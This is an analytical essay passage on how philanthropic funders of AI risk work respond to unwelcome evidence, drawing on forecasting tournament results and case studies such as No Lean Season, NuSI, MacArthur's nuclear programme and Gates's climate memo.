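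Most of the commissioned forecasts came due before ChatGPT appeared or shortly afterwards. The 2022 tournament, whose forecasters also underestimated AI, provides a later test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that later came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
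| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If one treats each group as a single forecaster, any one of the four results alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. That range is a more reasonable estimate of how much credibility the experts should gain than the combined figure of about 65 to 1, which assumes the results are independent. They aren't, because all four reflect rapid improvement in language models.

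Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology, where they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect fast change in their own subjects, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

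These results support people at Coefficient Giving who expected AI to improve quickly, but they don't show how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a smaller study also by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

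The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a more promising way to test a funder's estimate than asking how fast AI improves, because each side says beforehand which events would count against its view.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had a separate Forecasting Fund, which supported work such as tournaments, prediction platforms and studies of forecasting methods. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million for AI tools that would help people forecast and reason better. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications in early February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

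Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund became inactive on 30 March, and Coefficient Giving gave no reason for closing it. It still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund. One commenter put the forecasting fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which would be less than 5% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

A sceptic could conclude that Coefficient Giving had become less willing to test its beliefs. Forecasting research had given it some of its most unwelcome estimates, and the fund had existed partly to improve judgements about AI risk. Staff whose programme depends on AI risk being high may now have more influence over whether anyone pays for another such estimate.

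Coefficient Giving may also have decided that more precise forecasts would rarely change a grant, because its risk estimate was already well above the level that justifies spending. In its request for proposals, the fund made a similar point about elections, where most people won't know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%. The fund also expected AI systems to match the best human forecasters soon, at a much lower cost, which made it less attractive to keep paying for human ones.

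*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that forecasting grants have achieved very little. Its author was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. He estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and could find hardly any important decisions that it had improved. He thought the money kept coming because members of the community enjoy forecasting and have made it part of their culture.

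The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence on governments and AI companies was confidential, but he gave a public example. The tournament's participants had predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. These predictions helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests. The chief executive had an interest in defending the institute, which depends on philanthropic funding, but he also admitted that most forecasters had done poorly on AI. In his example, the forecasts changed which AI work Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, but didn't give it cause to reconsider why it funded AI work in the first place.

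If the closure happened because the forecasts were of little use for decisions, Coefficient Giving should still be willing to fund forecasts that could move its estimate past an important threshold. Its future forecasting grants will therefore be better evidence than the closure. A grant to study whether people are likely to lose control of AI would be stronger evidence than one for another forecast of test scores.

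### The researchers who left

Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had done much of Open Philanthropy's research on whether its beliefs about AI were right. Carlsmith recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the organisation was setting up a "Worldview Investigations" team when he joined in 2019. An early summary of the ideas the team would test was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". This work included Davidson's reports on the arrival of AGI and on economic growth, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

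The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy could follow it, and then either accept it or explain what was wrong. The team's model was GiveWell's published analysis of bed nets, which sceptics can check in detail. Carlsmith says the team knew that most people would never read its reports so closely, but thought that making this possible would keep its thinking healthy. When he, Davidson and Cotra left in 2025, Coefficient Giving lost three of the people best able to say whether its premise still held.

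Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic because he thought helping to design the character of its AI system, Claude, might be the most useful thing he could do, not because anyone had stopped him from asking hard questions. In his post about the move, he called Open Philanthropy "so supportive of genuine inquiry", though he also wrote that it had many flaws. People are usually polite about a former employer, and he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. But he was frank about Anthropic, writing that he wasn't as sure as he would like to be that it was good for the world.

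Karnofsky had left earlier. He helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and later moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Neither he nor Carlsmith had decided that the danger was small. Berger gave no individual reasons for Davidson's and Cotra's departures, but was glad that outside organisations such as Forethought and METR could now do this kind of research. Their staff might find it easier to publish an unwelcome estimate than Coefficient Giving's employees would, unless they also depended on Coefficient Giving for money. Berger wrote that it could support such work in some cases.

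Some of the team's research had already moved beyond whether AI was dangerous. Carlsmith mentions work on how people might make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, and on when to be honest with them. A funder confident that the danger was real would reasonably study these questions, but the answers wouldn't show whether its confidence was justified.

If Coefficient Giving rebuilds its team, Berger wants the new researchers to do a more practical job: helping to turn outside research into a grantmaking strategy. As an example, he said that a good theoretical paper on using AI to do safety research still leaves a funder far from a plan for spending money. Researchers with that job could improve how Coefficient Giving spends its AI budget, but they would have little reason to ask whether the budget should be smaller.

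## What have funders of other causes done with unwelcome evidence?

Neither Karnofsky nor Berger had to give up a programme when he changed his mind, so examples of philanthropists doing that after bad news have to come from other causes. Four cases are fairly well documented: a loan scheme in Bangladesh, a test of a theory of obesity, a programme to reduce nuclear risk, and Bill Gates's 2025 memo on climate change. The loan scheme failed a large experiment in its first year at full scale. The evidence in the other three cases was less clear, and it is harder to tell how much it influenced the funders.

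### No Lean Season

Every autumn, before the main harvest, farm labourers in northern Bangladesh run short of work and food. No Lean Season, a programme of the charity Evidence Action, lent poor households enough for a bus fare and a few nights' lodging so that someone could look for work elsewhere. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, report that about 35% of households sent a migrant without a loan, and that offering a loan raised this by 22 to 25 percentage points in early trials in 2008 and 2014. In villages where most eligible households received an offer, the increase was 40 points. A 2013 trial failed, possibly because of political violence that year.

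On GiveWell's advice, Good Ventures gave Evidence Action $250,000 in 2014 to develop promising programmes, and later about $2.7 million to expand one of them, No Lean Season, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. In November 2017 GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities and estimated that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash. It was the first top charity to come out of GiveWell's incubation grants, so a failure would reflect on GiveWell's judgement. Good Ventures then gave another $11.5 million, bringing its total to about $14 million.

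Evidence Action kept testing the programme as it grew. Karen Levy described its policy to WJCT (2019): if a programme turned out to have no impact, "then we'll shut it down". In 2017 it offered loans to 158,155 households, nearly ten times as many as the year before. A local lender ran the scheme, and researchers randomly chose 40 of its 110 branches to offer loans. They compared villages near those branches with villages near branches that offered none. In the districts where the early trials had taken place, the loans raised migration by only 4 percentage points, which could have been chance, and had no significant effect on income or food consumption.

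After seeing preliminary results in September 2018, GiveWell halved its estimate of the good No Lean Season did per dollar. It had assumed the programme would achieve 80% of the best result from the 2014 trial, and it now assumed 40%. By the end of the year, GiveWell had taken the programme off its list and Evidence Action had stopped raising money for it. Even the reduced assumption was somewhat optimistic. If the best result was 40 points, GiveWell was assuming an increase of 16, but a second large trial in 2018 later found an increase of 12 points in the original districts and none in the new ones.

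Evidence Action closed the programme in June 2019 without waiting for the second trial. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* describes an allegation that the local partner had asked for permission to bribe an official who could license the programme. Evidence Action had already ended the partnership, and its investigators learned little more because the partner would not cooperate. The charity explains in *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that replacing the partner might have taken one or two years, which wasn't worthwhile after the disappointing trial, though migration loans may still work. The trial is enough to explain why GiveWell withdrew its recommendation, but Evidence Action might not have closed the programme without the bribery allegation.

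GiveWell planned to move its unspent money to Evidence Action's deworming programme and to advise Good Ventures to reduce its next deworming grant by the same amount. Evidence Action therefore gained nothing from the switch, but it had other work for its staff. GiveWell's reputation gave it a reason to be honest. It publishes scores for its own forecasts, and it wrote that if its list of top charities never changed, it was probably being too cautious or too uncritical.

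Mitchell and colleagues think the loans reached the wrong people. The lender judged its loan officers by how many loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those who already planned to migrate. The lender's own records could not have revealed this, because about 41% of eligible households migrated with a loan in 2018, the same share as in the successful 2008 trial. The comparison with villages that had no loans showed that many of these people would have migrated anyway. Counts of the people trained by an AI safety grant likewise can't show how many would have been trained without it.

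### The Nutrition Science Initiative

Most nutrition scientists think people get fat by eating too many calories of any kind. The journalist Gary Taubes and the physician Peter Attia thought carbohydrates were the main cause, because they raise insulin, a hormone that drives energy into fat stores. In 2012 they launched the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) to pay for rigorous tests. They hoped the results would help more than halve obesity in the United States by 2025.

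NuSI's main funder was the foundation of John Arnold, a former natural gas trader, and his wife Laura. The foundation aimed to improve weak areas of science. According to WIRED's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade*, it gave NuSI $4.7 million in 2012 and in 2013 promised another $35.5 million over five years.

NuSI began well by recruiting scientists who disagreed with its founders. Kevin Hall of the National Institutes of Health expected a low-carbohydrate diet to have only a tiny effect on how much energy people burn. He took part because the contract gave NuSI no control over the conclusions he and his colleagues published. The researchers housed 17 overweight men in research wards for eight weeks and controlled everything they ate. The men got half their calories from carbohydrates for the first four weeks and only 5% for the next four, while their total calories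 stayed the same. Hall (2019) explains in *Mystery or method?* that the men should have burned more energy after the switch if the founders' theory was right.

In sealed chambers that measure energy use, the men burned only 60 to 100 more calories a day, and the increase faded after two weeks. A second method, which doesn't require a chamber, gave an increase of 150. Hall said that the study and an earlier one of his "basically falsify" the theory.

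Taubes rejected the study's unwelcome conclusion, telling WIRED that the study was a failure. The men had lost weight during the first four weeks, when their weight was supposed to stay the same, and there was no comparison group to show whether the new diet caused the change. These are serious weaknesses, but everyone involved had known from the start about the lack of a comparison group. When NuSI dissolved, Taubes (2021) listed the same weaknesses again, but he still took some encouragement from the study, presenting its 150-calorie figure as difficult to reconcile with the orthodox view.

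NuSI's relations with Hall's group deteriorated after NuSI saw the results in September 2014. NuSI sent long criticisms and pushed for changes to the planned follow-up study. The following April, the researchers wrote to ask for their academic freedom back, though Taubes says NuSI kept to its contracts and never threatened that freedom. Stephan Guyenet, a writer on obesity who had endorsed NuSI in 2012, became one of its critics. In *A more complete picture of the collapse of NuSI*, he corrects some of his earlier accusations after talking to Attia, but still believes that NuSI broke its promise not to interfere. Attia told him that NuSI had wanted an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a study together. Guyenet liked the idea in general but pointed out that NuSI had proposed it only after the bad results.

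The Arnolds' foundation responded differently. At the start of 2016 it replaced NuSI's yearly contract with a series of three-month ones, and by the end of the summer it had decided not to pay for the follow-up. NuSI received about $14 million less than the foundation had promised. But the foundation then invited proposals from other researchers on sugar, carbohydrates and fat, and gave $12 million to David Ludwig of Harvard to run the study that Hall's group had been preparing. It was reasonable to keep funding research on the question, because a study of 17 men couldn't settle it.

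NuSI's larger trials didn't settle it either. One assigned 609 people to eat less fat or less carbohydrate for a year. Guyenet reports in *The second NuSI funded diet trial has arrived* that those who cut fat lost 5.3 kg on average and those who cut carbohydrates lost 6.0 kg, and that their insulin response didn't predict which diet would work better for them. But a trial that Ludwig led favoured the theory. Among 164 people who had already lost weight, those who ate the least carbohydrate afterwards burned the most energy.

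The foundation may have had other reasons to drop NuSI. Attia, NuSI's best fundraiser, had resigned at the end of 2015, and NuSI's directors had quarrelled with Hall's group in front of Arnold. The foundation declined to explain its decision to WIRED. It moved its money from a team that doubted the theory to Ludwig, whose earlier work supported it. That could look suspicious, but the foundation chose Ludwig after an open call for proposals, and Hall had already resigned.

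Taubes told WIRED that he sometimes said to his wife that he might be a quack, and added that "all quacks are sure they're right."

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear risk

The case most like AI risk is the MacArthur Foundation's funding of work on nuclear weapons, which began in the 1980s. Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, gives a funder no useful feedback before it happens. In 2015 the foundation began concentrating its money on a few "Big Bets", programmes with ambitious goals and a time limit. Its nuclear programme aimed to strengthen international control of the uranium and plutonium that can go into weapons. The foundation gave about $100 million to the nuclear field between 2015 and 2020.

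The MacArthur Foundation hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact in 2017 to follow the progress of its Nuclear Challenges programme. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) combined findings gathered between May 2019 and June 2020. A randomised trial was impossible, so the evaluators had to judge whether the grants and outside events were leading towards the programme's goal. Some of those events were discouraging, such as the United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

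The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* summarises the evaluators' finding that grantees had significantly helped to reduce nuclear risk by developing credible policies, contributing to small reductions in nuclear material, and helping governments keep talking to one another. But neither the grants nor the political situation offered a "line-of-sight" to the programme's main goal. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final round of about $30 million in grants.

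The foundation had not concluded that nuclear weapons were less dangerous than it thought. As it left, it was still warning that a single detonation could change society. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, by programme officers Kalionzes and Schlater, described how much nuclear risk had worsened that year, but the foundation still went ahead with its withdrawal. In the simple formula for the good done per dollar, its doubts were about the share of the risk that another dollar could remove, while its estimates of the chance and the harm stayed high.

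Doubts about how well grants work can affect funding as much as doubts about the danger itself. In the earlier comparison, AI grants did three times as much good as bed nets if the risk was 15%. If the grants reduce that risk by only a third as much as the funder assumed, they do no more good than bed nets. An AI safety funder could therefore conclude that it should spend less on grants without withdrawing any of its warnings, which makes such bad news easier to accept. MacArthur's bad news was even easier to accept because the evaluators had praised its grantees.

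The evaluation may not have determined the MacArthur Foundation's decision to end its nuclear programme. The foundation calls it one of several inputs to the strategy review by its staff and board. *MacArthur Foundation's New Work* shows that all four of the first Big Bets had scheduled endings: nuclear weapons in 2023, Nigeria in 2024, criminal justice in 2025 and climate in 2026. A programme with a time limit would presumably have ended at some point whatever the evaluators found. But Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear work, told Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had decided to wind it down on the basis of a midpoint review (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*).

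It is also unclear whether leaving was the right response. The evaluators had tested the grants against one ambitious goal with a deadline. A funder following Berger's marginalist rule would instead have asked whether the smaller achievements were worth their cost compared with other uses of the money, and might have concluded that they were. Few other donors were paying for this work. Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year even after new funders arrived, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that the nuclear field had suffered more than the others MacArthur was leaving.

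### Bill Gates on climate change

Bill Gates has long campaigned against global warming, and in 2015 he started Breakthrough Energy to speed up clean technology. He has also given heavily to global health. In October 2025, shortly before a United Nations climate conference in Brazil, he published a memo, *Three tough truths about climate*, that criticised a "doomsday view" of climate change. Gates (2025) called the problem serious but said the world had made great progress, and he argued that governments shouldn't cut health and development aid to pay for reducing emissions. He wanted them to judge climate policies by how much they improved people's lives. He complained that the doomsday outlook was "diverting resources" from more effective ways to help people in a warming world, as quoted in ThePrint.

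Worland (2025) wrote in Time that the memo had "ignited a firestorm", and Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* records an event at which climate scientists gathered at short notice to respond. According to Dawn, Gates had predicted that some climate advocates would call him a hypocrite because of his own carbon footprint.

The timing of the memo makes it hard to tell whether evidence or politics moved Gates. He pointed to progress on emissions, which would be a good reason to worry less about the worst outcomes. But he was not responding to a single new study, and others had reached similar conclusions much earlier. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, agreed that climate change was a real risk but not an existential one, and said he had been making related arguments since 2008. Politics had changed more abruptly. By October 2025 the American government had made deep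 cuts to foreign aid and turned against climate policy, so a donor who depended on governments to fund vaccines had reason to sound less alarmed about the climate.

Gates might also have changed his priorities without changing his mind about the climate or trying to please anyone. If governments cut health aid, clinics lose money for their most useful work, so an extra dollar given to them does more good than before. A donor who compares what an extra dollar would do for each cause would then shift attention towards health, even if the facts about global warming stayed the same. This explanation fits the memo well, since Gates asked world leaders to consider whether they were spending limited climate money on the right things, according to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*.

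The memo was also more favorable to his own projects than to other people's. He questioned the emphasis on near-term emissions targets but wanted more support for technological breakthroughs and for reducing the extra cost of clean products, which is the work Breakthrough Energy does. Publishing the memo lost him some goodwill among climate campaigners, but its main points didn't require him to give up anything he was funding.

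### When did the evidence win?

The cases differ in how quickly results arrived, how clear they were, how closely people associated the funder with the cause, and whether the funder had other uses for its money.

| Funder | Results | Association with the cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell and Good Ventures, on No Lean Season | Within about a year, from a large randomised trial | Weak: one charity out of nine | Many |
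| Arnold Foundation, on obesity | After about two years, from a small and disputed study | Weak: known for improving science in general | Several |
| NuSI, on obesity | The same study | Complete | None |
| MacArthur Foundation, on nuclear risk | After about five years, from evaluators' judgement | Strong: in the field since the 1980s | Several |
| Gates, on climate | No single result | Strong, but also known for global health | Health and development |

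The most useful comparison is between NuSI and the Arnolds' foundation, because they saw the same results. NuSI existed to test one theory that its founders had promoted in public, and it tried to gain more control over the research. The foundation could fund other researchers or other subjects without embarrassment. The contrast is roughly what one would expect from the experiments on escalation of commitment, but it doesn't show whether NuSI's close association with the theory or its lack of an alternative mattered.

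MacArthur's exit suggests that a funder with other plans for its money can leave a cause even when the results are unclear. Clear results may matter more to outsiders who want to know why it left. A large failed trial is the obvious explanation if the funder withdraws within months. But when the evidence is an evaluator's judgement or a general sense of progress, a scheduled ending or a change of government explains the decision about as well as the evidence does.

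AI risk funders can't expect clear results about the probability of a catastrophe, for the reasons given earlier. But they could hire an outside evaluator, as MacArthur did, and ask whether their AI safety grants are likely to achieve their goals before AGI arrives. Some signs of failure would appear within a few years.

The funders differ on the other two conditions. Tallinn and Coefficient Giving are both closely associated with AI risk, but Tallinn gives mainly to that cause, while Coefficient Giving has other large programmes. Moskovitz and Tuna are in a similar position to the Arnolds, because they can move their money to malaria and still be philanthropists with a good record. A researcher on the AI team is more like Taubes, since she would have to find a new subject. If the donors rely on that team to estimate the risk, their freedom to move their money will help only if she reports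 unwelcome evidence.

Moskovitz and Tuna have accepted a reversal before, on No Lean Season, which their foundation Good Ventures funded. This is some evidence about their character as donors, but that reversal was easy to accept. GiveWell did the analysis, the result came from a large trial, and the couple weren't known for their views on seasonal migration. The $14 million was also small compared with their AI grants. Coefficient Giving committed about 24 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

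### The reversals nobody publishes

These cases don't show how often philanthropists follow unwelcome evidence, because charities have more reason to publicise closing a programme after a failed trial than ignoring the result. The founders of one family planning charity closed it after re-examining the evidence. They write in Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down* that such decisions are "the exception rather than the rule" in international development, which spends more than $200 billion a year.

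Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 programmes receive a bad evaluation. Their funders close 20 and continue 80, but publish accounts of ten of the closures and only four of the decisions to continue. A reader of these 14 accounts may conclude that funders follow the evidence about 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

The sample also leaves out funders who never asked for an evaluation. GiveWell wrote in 2018 that it had dealt with hundreds of organisations and that very few had tested their programmes as rigorously as Evidence Action. A charity that agrees to a large trial is probably more willing than most to act on the result. Some other omissions make funders look less willing to act on evidence than they are, because a funder can let a disappointing grant expire without telling anyone why.

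Published explanations can make a closure look more principled than it was. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* opens by describing the charity's high standards, but one of the four programmes listed, a reading scheme in Kenya, stopped mainly because its funding ran out. Evidence Action decided not to expand two others after inconclusive or ambiguous evaluations.

A fairer sample would start with evaluations that funders announced before anyone knew the results. Mitchell and colleagues registered their trial in a public database for economic experiments. Someone could take every charity programme in that database, find those with disappointing results, and check what happened to their funding two years later. Funders of AI safety rarely run trials, but they could announce each outside review of their strategy when they commission it, which would make unwelcome findings harder to hide.
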